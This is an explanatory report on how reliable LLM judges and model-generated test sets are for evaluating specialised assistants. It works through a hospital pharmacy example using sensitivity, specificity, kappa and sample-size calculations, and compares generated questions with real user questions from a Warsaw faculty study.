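# Reliability of automated evaluation of language model outputs when people cannot assemble a test set

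## The parts of an automated evaluation and what it means for one to be reliable

Automated evaluation of language model outputs is the use of software to grade the text that a large language model (LLM) writes. If a question has one short answer, the software only has to compare strings. Grading a paragraph of advice requires reading it, and a second language model, called the judge, now usually does this. Developers of general chatbots can check a judge against public collections of questions and human ratings. Developers of specialised applications often have no test set (a collection of representative questions with answers that experts trust), and expert time is too expensive to produce one quickly. So they use models to write the questions and answers and to grade the outputs. The final percentage can look much the same whether the models do these steps well or badly.

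In an invented example, a hospital pharmacy keeps protocols on doses, dilutions and interactions, and an assistant built on a language model uses them to answer ward staff's questions. Before offering the assistant to every ward, the hospital needs to have 2,000 of its answers graded. One pharmacist has ten hours, enough to label 100 answers at six minutes each, so an automated judge has to grade the rest.

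The assistant under test uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), as do the systems in many studies of this subject. *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (Brehme, Ströhle and Breu, 2025), a review of 63 papers, divides such systems into indexing, retrieval and generation. In the hospital, indexing software cuts the protocols into passages and stores them in searchable form. When a nurse asks how fast to run an infusion, the retrieval step picks the few passages that best match the question. A language model is then given those passages and writes an answer. The retrieval step may return the adult protocol for a child, or the model may be given the right passage and copy the wrong number. Someone who reads only the answer may be unable to tell which error occurred, or that there was an error.

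### Four parts, and how each can fail unnoticed

The hospital's evaluation needs questions, a standard for a right answer, a judge and a summary score. The standard may be a reference answer written beforehand, the protocol passage itself, or a rubric (a list of written criteria). *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the judging step as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item and an optional reference, and returns a result, an explanation and feedback. This function doesn't cover writing the questions or averaging the results, where a good deal can go wrong.

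Suppose the judge passes 84% of the assistant's answers. If a model wrote the questions from the protocols, every question has an answer there and probably uses the protocols' vocabulary. Ward staff abbreviate, leave out the patient's weight and ask about drugs that no protocol covers, so the pass rate on their questions could be far lower. Brehme and colleagues point out a related problem with public question sets, which rely on public knowledge that was already in the training data of the model being tested. That model can therefore often answer without retrieving anything.

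The standard can contain the same mistake as the assistant's answer. If a model writes a reference answer from a superseded protocol and the assistant retrieves the same protocol, the two doses match and the error counts as a success. A correct reference can cause the opposite error, in which a right answer is marked wrong because it differs from the reference. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) faced this problem when it turned exam questions into open-ended ones, because the official answer may not be the only right one. Grading by the answer key alone would therefore be insufficient.

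Judges can be too lenient and still produce scores that look ordinary. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with clinicians on whether medical answers showed appropriate uncertainty, using 50 items. Each judge was too lenient between 10 and 16 times and too strict between 1 and 4 times. The two independent clinicians agreed only moderately with each other, so part of this gap depends on which clinician sets the standard. Still, four judges that are lenient in the same way will largely agree with each other, and the hospital could not detect the problem from their scores.

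The last step is averaging. Suppose 1,800 of the questions concern routine matters such as storage and timing, and 88% of those answers pass, while the other 200 concern children's doses, and 48% pass. The overall pass rate is (1,584 + 96) ÷ 2,000, again 84%. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* that their judge rated accuracy too high and thoroughness too low on summaries of German clinical reports. These errors would partly cancel in a pooled average.

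### Repeatability and validity

A judge is repeatable if it returns the same verdicts when it grades the same 2,000 answers twice, and valid if it passes what the pharmacist would accept and fails what the pharmacist would reject. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, which ties repeatability to random error and validity to systematic error. Measurement theory calls repeatability "reliability", but in the everyday sense a reliable evaluation must also be valid. The paper argues that research on judges has concentrated on repeatability and left validity underexplored. One likely reason is that testing repeatability takes only computing time, while testing validity requires people.

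A judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models scored 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. One model gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, the other for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 is a perfect linear match, although the raters correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. These were weak judges grading the output of a still weaker model, so the size of the gap is poor evidence about the best current judges.

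More widely used models can have the same problem. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including the frontier models of April 2026. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, scored above 0.95 on self-agreement but also showed the strongest position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in a pair. High self-agreement doesn't rule out this bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would repeat itself perfectly. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that judges repeat over 95% of their verdicts when the setting for randomness in the model's output is zero, and as few as 70% when it is one. A developer can therefore make verdicts more repeatable by lowering this setting, but that may not make them more valid.

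Repeatability is still worth checking, because verdicts that change from run to run cannot match the pharmacist's opinion closely. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) first tests whether the judge measures consistently, for instance when the wording of its prompt changes, and compares the judge with people only if it passes.

### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

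That comparison needs numbers. Suppose the pharmacist accepts 80 of the 100 labelled answers and rejects 20, and that the judge passes 76 of the 80 and fails 12 of the 20. Sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable answers that the judge passes:

sensitivity = acceptable answers passed ÷ all acceptable answers = 76 ÷ 80 = 0.95

Specificity is the share of truly unacceptable answers that the judge fails:

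specificity = unacceptable answers failed ÷ all unacceptable answers = 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60

Judge and pharmacist agree on 76 + 12 = 88 answers out of 100. This sounds good until one considers a judge that passes everything without reading it, which would agree with the pharmacist on 80. Cohen's kappa (κ) removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them says "pass". With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ). Here the pharmacist passes 80% and the judge 84%, so pₑ = 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.704, and

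κ = (0.88 − 0.704) ÷ (1 − 0.704) = 0.59

The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Kappa depends on how common bad answers are. If the assistant improved until 95% of its answers were acceptable, the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would agree with the pharmacist more often (93% of the time) and yet have a kappa of about 0.44. A kappa measured on one system therefore may not hold for another. Sensitivity and specificity are also easier to act on, because they show separately how often the judge rejects good answers and how often it accepts bad ones.

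### Three uses of a score

Whether this judge is good enough depends on what the hospital wants from it. The hospital might want an absolute pass rate, which is the share of the assistant's answers that are acceptable. The judge's raw pass rate is 84%, and the true rate is 80%. In every 100 answers, the judge passes 8 bad ones and fails 4 good ones, and these mistakes partly offset each other, so the error is fairly small. An estimated pass rate can be accurate despite a fair number of wrong verdicts, provided that the mistakes balance or that somebody knows their rates and can correct for them.

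The hospital may instead want a ranking, for example of the current assistant against a new version. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both, its pass rate for each is 0.95p + 0.40(1 − p) = 0.40 + 0.55p, where p is the true share of acceptable answers. The better version still gets the higher pass rate, although a true lead of four points shrinks to about two. This is one reason to expect judges to be better at ranking than at single verdicts, a pattern that *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found in mathematical reasoning tasks.

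However, the condition about equal error rates can fail. In the audit by Pakull and colleagues, experts preferred human-written discharge summaries to model-written ones in 84.6% of pairs, but the judge did so in only 66.3%. Good results on rankings can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that a judge's ranking can more easily correlate highly with a human one when there are many systems of very unequal quality, whereas developers mostly compare a few strong systems or small variants of one.

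*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) shows how much a ranking can depend on the choice of judge. Five judges ranked the same nine systems, and the study compared each ranking with the human one using tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Two judges reached 0.889, two reached 0.667 and one reached 0.167. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so if there are no ties, these values correspond to 2, 6 and 15 pairs in the opposite order from the human ranking.

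The most demanding use is a verdict on a single output, for instance to hold back a wrong answer before a nurse reads it, because errors cannot average out. With a specificity of 0.60, the judge passes 160 of the 400 unacceptable answers among the 2,000, even though its overall pass rate is nearly correct. *From Calculation to Adjudication* advises against relying fully on individual verdicts in fields such as law and health care. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, stress that a majority vote by a panel of judges does not guarantee a reliable verdict on any particular item either.

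Pakull and colleagues estimated what would change if a hospital replaced its expert panel with a judge, in three formats close to these uses. When the judge scored single texts on a scale, 57.2% of the ratings changed category. When it compared two texts, 41.7% of the winners changed. When it looked for errors that could harm a patient, it missed about 10% of the major and critical ones, but it kept that figure low by also flagging many passages that had nothing wrong with them. The study covers six open-weight models and German texts from one hospital, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

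### From word overlap to model judges

Before language models could grade, developers used formulas to compare outputs with reference texts. BLEU (2002) counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference translation, ROUGE (2004) does something similar for summaries, and BERTScore (2020) compares numerical representations of meaning instead of words. Counting shared words works badly for a pharmacy, because "give with food" and "do not give with food" share most of their words. Scores from later metrics, which try to compare meaning, still depend on who wrote the reference. Abeysinghe and Circi (*The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications*, 2024) built a retrieval chatbot for education reports and scored it with one such metric, BLEURT. On questions that asked users to apply what they had read, the chatbot's answers scored 0.44 against an expert's reference answers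 and 0.24 against a novice's.

Model judges became a standard tool after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared the judgments of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with those of people in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, collected answers from six models, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose the better answer in each pair. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice in 85% of cases, and people agreed with one another in 81%. The often repeated claim that judges match people over 80% of the time comes from this study.

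Even for general chat, Norman and colleagues calculate that 85% agreement on this benchmark corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Ties seem to explain much of the drop. With ties included, GPT-4 and people agreed in 66% of cases, and guessing would give 33%, so kappa would be (0.66 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 0.49. The original study also found problems when GPT-4 judged correctness rather than preference. In 20 trials on mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times without a reference answer and 3 times with one.

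For specialised work, the larger difficulty is that a judge's agreement with people depends on whether those people are experts. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, repeated the pairwise comparison with 25 questions in dietetics and 25 in mental health. GPT-4 agreed with lay people 80% of the time in both fields, much as in the earlier study. It agreed with registered dietitians 64% of the time and with clinical psychologists 60%, where chance agreement would be 50%. Telling the model to act as an expert added four percentage points. The experts agreed with one another 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, so disagreement within the professions accounts for only part of the shortfall. In their written explanations, the experts objected to harmful or outdated advice that the judge often overlooked.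 The gap between lay and expert agreement is large, though 25 questions per field is a small sample.

GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer judges are far better at some judging tasks. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct labels, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026. Results in medicine are more mixed. The study of Polish medical exams gave a recent judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a reference answer for every question but found a kappa of only 0.649 against medical experts. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of clinical second opinions, cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. However, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports verdicts that closely approximated those of physicians on patients'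 questions about surgery, though it claims this only for that task.

Li and colleagues note that judging without a reference works poorly where the model lacks the relevant knowledge. A hospital pharmacy's own rule on dilution may appear nowhere outside the hospital, so a more capable judge would not be enough by itself.

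## Why representative questions and answers are hard to assemble in specialised fields

The hospital would depend far less on an unproven judge if it had several hundred questions from ward staff, each with an answer approved by its pharmacists. It may lack such a test set because pharmacists' time is too expensive, because nobody on the wards has used the assistant yet, or because the pharmacists would not agree on the answers. More money helps with the first problem, but it does little for the second and may do nothing for the third.

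### What expert-written test sets cost

Few developers publish how long their experts worked, but *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives clear figures for a test of legal work under Chinese law. Its 39 legal experts, a mix of practising lawyers and doctoral candidates, produced 850 questions with reference answers and about 12,500 rubric items. The work took an average of three hours per question, or about 2,550 hours in total.

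Medical test sets have needed even more people. For HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. This took a year, according to *TheraAgent* (2026), which reuses part of the benchmark. The physicians mainly supplied the standard for a good answer. Models generated most of the conversations, as *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, describes how the developers then filtered these for relevance and realism before the physicians wrote any criteria. The conversations are therefore not a sample of what patients and clinicians really ask.

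ClinConsensus is a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases that physicians wrote or adapted from practice, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Its 141 physicians needed about 8 hours for an easy case and 16 for a hard one, plus 2 to 4 hours for a colleague's review. Given the mix of easy and hard cases, that totals 34,600 to 39,600 hours. The reported cost is about 1.6 million yuan, which would mean paying physicians about 40 to 46 yuan (around six dollars) an hour. The cost is reported as an order-of-magnitude figure, and the hours may be rough too.

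A model can write questions for a tiny fraction of what it costs to employ experts. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks in 44 occupations, cost $566,296 to produce, or about $430 per task. The estimate multiplies 30 tasks per occupation by five expert reviews per task, 109 minutes per review and the occupation's mean hourly wage, then adds up the results for all occupations. The paper's own model-generated counterpart, with at least 50 prompts for each of 43 occupations, cost less than $1,000, or under 50 cents per prompt.

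Wan and colleagues rate their confidence in this estimate as "low-to-medium". They used 109 minutes, the time experts took to review a model's output, because OpenAI did not report how long experts took to review a new task. The calculation also leaves out the time spent drafting the tasks, so the true cost is probably higher. The two costs are not directly comparable, because the generated prompts come without expert answers and Wan and colleagues consider GDPval's tasks better in quality.

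Hiring a domain expert may not be enough to produce a usable test set. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) argues that whoever writes a test set must know what a correct answer is, how to turn that knowledge into a scoring scheme, how to draw a representative sample and how to run the resulting software. Very few people can do all four. This is a position paper and gives no data on how often projects fail for this reason, but the hospital's pharmacist would probably need help with at least the sampling and the software.

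Experts also tire of writing test conversations and grading answers. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for twelve weeks while it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Eighteen teaching experts, paid by the hour, typed replies to a model that played a lecturer, and produced just over 130 dialogues. One expert could get through only two or three at a sitting because the simulated problems kept repeating. Later the team asked experts to grade the chatbot's answers, but reading each conversation, deciding which criteria applied, and giving and justifying a rating soon proved too tedious. The three developers took over the grading, confident that working with the experts had taught them how an expert would judge. The gap between lay people and specialists in Szymanski's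 earlier study is a reason to doubt this. The 2026 study covers one team at one university, so it cannot show how common the pattern is.

### How many items are enough

Suppose the hospital wants to know the assistant's pass rate to within five percentage points. If p is the true pass rate and n the number of randomly chosen items, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). The margin is widest when p is 0.5, so a planner who does not know p uses that value:

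n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 385

Producing 385 items at PLawBench's rate of three hours each would take one person 1,155 hours, or about 29 working weeks. The pharmacist, who has ten hours, would produce three items.

Labelling an answer the assistant has already given is much quicker than writing a question, a reference answer and a rubric. At six minutes each, 385 labels would take 38.5 hours. The 100 labels the hospital can obtain give a margin of error of just under 10 percentage points, or about 8 if the true pass rate is near 80%. However, these labels apply only to the existing answers, so the hospital would need new ones if it changed the assistant, whereas it could reuse a written test set.

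The margin of error is also much wider for any subset of questions that has to be assessed separately. If a tenth of the questions concern children's doses, a random sample of 100 will include about ten of them, and ten labels give a margin of roughly 30 percentage points.

Rare and dangerous errors require even larger samples. Suppose experts check 300 answers and find none that are dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous answers were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 1%. The experts can therefore conclude only that the rate is probably below 1%, which still allows for up to 20 dangerous answers among the hospital's 2,000. To lower the limit to one in a thousand, they would have to check about 3,000 answers and find none that are dangerous.

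These formulas hold only for a random sample of real use, and benchmark builders often don't want one. ClinConsensus tested three models on the candidate cases and dropped the cases with combined scores above 50%. The remaining cases help distinguish between strong models, but they are unsuitable for estimating how often a model gives good answers in practice.

If cost is the only obstacle, the hospital can manage without a full test set. The judge can grade all 2,000 answers, and the hospital can use the pharmacist's 100 labels to estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct the pass rate. For rare dangerous errors, the hospital can plant known mistakes in answers and count how many the judge flags, instead of waiting for such errors to turn up in a sample.

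### Confidential and changing material

Privacy concerns can stop a team from collecting questions from the best source. The university team in the ethnographic study first planned to record real consultations between lecturers and teaching experts. It dropped the plan because obtaining consent would mean extra work, and recording might change the conversations and damage the trust they depended on. Next it staged a few conversations with four volunteers, but the transcripts were laborious to clean and didn't read like exchanges with a chatbot. The team then built the simulated lecturer and checked whether its questions were realistic by using a language model as judge, with criteria written by a team member. The automated scores were between good and excellent, but their reliability is hard to judge because a team without authentic questions has little to compare the simulation with.

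Some experts in the study were also uneasy about putting their professional "tips and tricks" into a system that might do their job. They took part because colleagues at their university ran the project, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial one.

It is sometimes possible to anonymise real material, as Shi and colleagues did with court judgments and records of legal consultations. In a pharmacy, however, removing details that may identify a patient, such as age, weight and other drugs, can also remove the information needed to choose the right dose. Confidentiality also limits borrowing test material. The ClinConsensus team has put only its 900 easiest cases online, without reference answers, and shares the rest on request for non-commercial research. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners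 who used language models at work, but gave them a prepared task because confidentiality agreements might have covered their own data.

Somebody then has to keep the finished test set up to date. Daniel and colleagues describe benchmarks as something people build once and can run forever on each new system, though they leave open how to update them. Reusing a benchmark forever seems more plausible for transcription than for law or pharmacy, where the correct answer can change. If the pharmacy revised a fifth of its protocols each year, 77 of 385 reference answers could go out of date annually, and the assistant would lose marks for following the current protocol. Having a model rewrite the answers from memory would be risky. Of six leading models whose errors Shi and colleagues analysed, five cited old or repealed statutes in some answers. Source-grounded judging avoids much of this trouble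 because the judge compares each answer with the protocol now in force, but somebody still has to make sure the judge receives the current version.

### When nobody has used the system yet

Even if pharmacists had time to write thousands of careful questions before launch, the hospital would still not know what ward staff will ask. The overall pass rate of 84% in the earlier example was based on the assumption that children's doses made up 10% of the questions. If they turned out to make up 30%, the rate would be 0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 48% = 76%, with no change in the assistant. This eight-point shift is larger than the five-point margin of error for 385 items, and a larger test set with the wrong mix would not reduce it.

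Developers who lack representative questions often test a system on inputs they imagine it will see, as Shankar and colleagues note. Experts who write questions tend to include what an expert would consider relevant. According to Shi and colleagues, real clients in legal consultations omit key facts, hide unfavourable ones and use legal terms loosely, for instance by saying they were "defrauded" when the legal definition of fraud does not apply. PLawBench deliberately imitates this behaviour, which was possible because lawyers had long experience of such clients. For a new kind of tool, there may be no comparable experience of how people will use it. For example, ward staff probably telephone the pharmacy with difficult questions now, but might ask an assistant many simple ones that they would never have phoned about.

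Records of other people's chatbot use provide few of the questions needed. Wan and colleagues searched about 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for questions related to 2,087 work activities in the United States. They found at least 50 suitable questions for only 143 of the activities, or 6.9%. They estimated that a more expensive search might have raised this to at most 38.6%, which would still leave most activities without an adequate public record. People may also ask a general assistant different questions from those they would ask a pharmacy's tool.

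Correcting for the judge's errors cannot fix an unrepresentative set of questions, because the set can be unrepresentative even if the judge grades every answer correctly. Before launch, the hospital can compare the generated questions with any real ones it has, such as notes of telephone enquiries, and report a pass rate for each kind of question. It can then try the assistant on one ward and recalculate the overall pass rate once it knows how often each kind of question comes up.

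### When experts disagree about the answer

HealthBench provides the largest body of evidence on how much qualified people disagree when they grade a model's answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a response met a given criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and their verdicts differed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, so two who guessed at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. Cohen's kappa between physicians is therefore a little under 0.4.

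Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated how much each source contributed to the variation in verdicts. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4%, differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. This last figure overstates the disagreement, because the statistical model has no term for the response being graded and so the remainder also includes real differences in whether responses meet a criterion. The low figure for strictness is more informative, since it suggests that replacing a few harsh or lenient graders would change little. In a separate analysis of split verdicts, the choice of criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation, and no medical specialty differed reliably from any other.

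Physicians disagreed more often when prompts lacked context or were ambiguous, which is something developers can change. In a separate process, physicians had already tagged many of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Verdicts were split in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where medicine has no settled answer. When the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, 28.0% were split, and the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. Physicians can evidently agree that a response handles an open medical question well, but they have more trouble when each of them has to guess the patient's situation. However, these tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of it comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

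Ward staff leave facts such as the child's weight out of their questions. If the hospital added these facts to the test questions, the pharmacists would probably agree more often, but the questions would be less like the ones ward staff ask. It may be better to keep each question as asked and agree beforehand on how a good answer should handle the missing facts, for example by asking for the weight before giving a dose.

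Experts can also give different answers that are all acceptable. Physicians wrote responses to 285 ClinConsensus cases, and other physicians judged that these met only 34% of the criteria on average. Either competent physicians leave out much that their colleagues consider important, or lists of 30 criteria include more than a good answer needs. In law, Shi and colleagues state that a question seldom has one correct answer, and they prioritise sound reasoning over the usual practice of having several people label the same item.

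Hiring more experts to label each answer shows how much they disagree, but may not resolve the disagreement. Where it persists, there is no single "true" pass rate, and the hospital would do better to report the range of pass rates that its pharmacists' different standards produce. It can also send disputed kinds of question to a person instead of relying on the automated judge.

### Criteria that change while people grade

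Even one expert may not have a fixed standard in advance. Shankar and colleagues gave their nine practitioners 100 outputs from a model that extracted names of people, products and other entities from social media posts. The participants chose criteria and graded some of the outputs while a tool built automatic checks from their choices. Five of the nine changed their criteria as they graded, adding new ones when they met unexpected kinds of error and reinterpreting old ones. Two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing the outputs they wanted to require this only of most entities. One admitted to marking an acceptable output as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades. The researchers use the term "criteria drift" for this pattern, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but change those criteria as they grade.

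Later research on grading tools has taken up the idea. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) objects to tools that make users state all their criteria at the start, and *RubricCraft* (2026) treats the study as the closest precedent for its own checks on the criteria given to a judge. The problem may be widespread, since the 19 practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) had to assess qualities specific to their product and often hard to define.

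It is less clear how much specialists' criteria drift. Shankar and colleagues doubt that their participants' criteria would have stabilised with more time, because the participants were adapting to the model's outputs, and a new model would produce different ones. But the participants were software practitioners doing an unfamiliar task. A pharmacist who applies written protocols probably starts with firmer views, at least about doses. In the university project, teaching experts who revised the developers' draft criteria mostly clarified the wording, and made no major changes after trying the chatbot. However, they had only 90 minutes and could not see how a change in wording affected the judge's scores.

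A simple precaution is to read some outputs before finalising the rubric. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought everyone should look at 20 first. This would take the hospital's pharmacist two of the ten hours and leave 80 labels for checking the judge. The first 20 labels should not count towards that check unless the pharmacist grades those answers again, because some of the labels may reflect criteria the pharmacist has since abandoned.

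## Collecting or generating test questions and checking them against real use

The hospital needs 2,000 test questions before anyone can grade the assistant's answers. It can take them from records of real use, ask future users for them, or have a language model write them from the protocols. If the assistant holds conversations, a model can also play the user. Records and surveys provide real questions, but few or none before launch. A model can write as many questions as the hospital wants, but they tend to differ from real ones in ways that change the assistant's score.

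### Where questions can come from

Usage logs are the best source of test questions where they exist, because a random sample of them covers the topics users ask about, in the right proportions and in the users' own wording. Once a ward has tried the assistant for a few weeks, its log can replace most of the generated questions for that ward. The log may still understate some needs, since a nurse who gets a bad answer about a child's dose may telephone the pharmacy with later questions instead of asking the assistant.

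Before launch, the hospital can run a short survey. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, advise developers to collect 50 to 100 real questions from intended users before deploying any retrieval-based system. They asked students at their faculty in Warsaw what they had recently needed to know, and 89 students gave 322 different questions, or between three and four each. At that rate, the hospital would need only 15 to 30 nurses and doctors. Asking what people recently needed to know is probably safer than asking what they would type into an assistant they have never seen.

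A hundred survey questions cannot cover every protocol, but a model can quickly write several questions about each one. Simulated users are necessary only for testing conversations, where the user's next message depends on what the assistant asked. For example, if the assistant asks for a child's weight before giving a dose, a fixed list of questions cannot supply the user's reply.

### How a generator with controls works

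The simplest way to generate questions is to give a model one document after another with the same prompt. In *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana*, Filice, Karnin and colleagues (2025) tried this on 147 papers about coronaviruses and found that 92% of the questions shared a four-word sequence with another question in the set. Their tool, DataMorgana, reduced this to 37% by varying the prompt.

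The developer first describes the expected users and questions in ordinary language and can give each category a probability. For the coronavirus papers, the users were patients, doctors, clinical researchers and public health authorities. Filice and colleagues also classified questions in four ways: factual or open-ended, with or without some background about the user, in one of four styles ranging from a natural sentence to bare search keywords, and worded like the document or unlike it. These combine into 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 32 kinds of question for each type of user. DataMorgana then builds the test set one question at a time:

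1. It draws one type of user and one category from each classification of questions, according to the probabilities. In the pharmacy this might give a newly qualified nurse and a factual question without background, typed as keywords and worded unlike the protocol.
2. It picks a document at random, say the protocol for an antibiotic infusion.
3. It puts the descriptions and the document into a prompt and asks a model for three candidate questions with answers. The prompt explains that real users cannot see the document, so the questions must not refer to it.
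4. It discards candidates that break these instructions or whose answers are unfaithful to the document, and keeps one of the rest.

Most of the gain in variety came from the question categories. Removing them raised the share of questions that had a four-word sequence in common with another question from 37% back to 91%, while removing the user categories raised it only to 40%.

The tool's weak point is that a developer without logs has to guess the probabilities, and a wrong guess produces the wrong mix of questions. Filice and colleagues measured how varied the questions were but did not test whether their mix matched real traffic. The tool also writes only questions that the documents answer.

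*CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a later generator, adds control over document coverage and deliberately writes unanswerable questions. A model infers a few likely types of user from the documents and labels the concepts in each passage. Software then groups related concepts into clusters. For each question, the generator selects one passage or several that a reader would need together. It also selects a type of user and one of eight purposes, such as looking up a fact or checking whether a rule applies. It prioritizes documents that have few questions so far.

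Each draft then goes through several checks. A model playing the chosen user checks whether such a person would ask the question. Ordinary software confirms that every supporting quotation appears word for word in its source. Another model checks that the quotations are enough to answer the question and that the question does not give the answer away. CoverSynth rejects a draft that still fails after two repairs.

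CoverSynth makes unanswerable questions by altering questions that have passed. For example, the original question might be about the maximum infusion rate for a 12 kg child. If CoverSynth removes the weight, the assistant should ask for it, and if CoverSynth substitutes a condition that no protocol covers, the assistant should decline to answer. CoverSynth also inserts false premises or ambiguous references. It keeps an altered question only if one model confirms the flaw and a second model, prompted to find an answer in the documents, fails to find one.

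Sharma and colleagues compared CoverSynth's question sets with existing ones for five document collections. The existing sets had no questions on 31% to 59% of the concept clusters, while CoverSynth's sets missed 0% to 18%. CoverSynth's questions were also much harder on one collection, where every retrieval system tested found all the necessary documents for 91% of the human-written questions but only 12% of the generated ones.

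This helps developers tell strong systems apart, but it does not show that the generated questions are more realistic. Sharma and colleagues state that their quotation check does not test whether questions represent user traffic. CoverSynth also spreads its questions almost evenly across the types of user it has inferred, although real use is rarely that even.

### Generated and authentic questions at a Warsaw faculty

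Kucia and Gawlik compared generated questions with real ones for a chatbot that answers students' questions about timetables, scholarships and procedures from their faculty's web pages and PDF files. They generated 1,851 questions with the default settings of Google's Gemini Notebook, and the 322 real questions came from their survey.

The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the authentic ones 6.8. A generated question might be about which administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, whereas students wrote "Session end date?" or "Timetable?". Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of the authentic questions and 8.3% of the generated ones. The academic calendar accounted for 7.5% of the authentic questions and none of the generated ones. Thesis procedures came up five times as often in the generated questions as in the authentic ones.

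For 157 of the authentic questions, or 49%, the annotators could not identify a single fixed page that held the answer. Some of these questions depended on live or personal information, and others were too vague. The generated set had no such questions, so it could not test whether the chatbot would decline a question or refer the student to a person. The other 165 authentic questions drew on only 53 pages, and a quarter of those questions needed the university's academic calendar. The generated questions drew on 165 pages.

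Kucia and Gawlik tested retrieval with Hit@5, the share of questions for which the right page appears among the first five results. They tried three configurations. Two search by similarity of meaning, and the third, called hybrid, also matches keywords.

| Configuration | Hit@5, generated questions | Hit@5, authentic questions | Fall in percentage points | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
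| ChromaDB, meaning only | 0.820 | 0.527 | 29.3 | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, meaning only | 0.849 | 0.545 | 30.4 | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, hybrid | 0.896 | 0.527 | 36.9 | 2.70 |

The hybrid configuration did best on the generated questions but had no advantage on the authentic ones. Keyword matching has many words to use in a long question, but only one in a question like "Timetable?" A developer who looked only at the generated questions would therefore have chosen the hybrid, which was eight times slower than the fastest retriever and no better on authentic questions.

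The Hit@5 scores on authentic questions, 0.545 and 0.527, correspond to 90 and 87 questions out of 165, which is too close to support a new ranking. The study is better evidence that the hybrid's advantage disappears than that the order reverses, as Kucia and Gawlik conclude. They also calculate that a program that always returned the same five popular pages would score 0.545 on the authentic questions, as much as the best retriever. Those five pages could only be chosen in hindsight, after seeing which pages these particular students wanted. Still, Hit@5 is evidently a poor measure of retrieval when so many questions need the same few pages.

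The difference in size between the two sets does not explain the fall. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, and the hybrid configuration scored at least 0.824 on every sample. The survey raises a more serious doubt, because people may write more briefly on a form than when they want an answer. The generator also ran on its default settings, and better instructions might have narrowed the gap.

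### Search logs from a Danish encyclopedia

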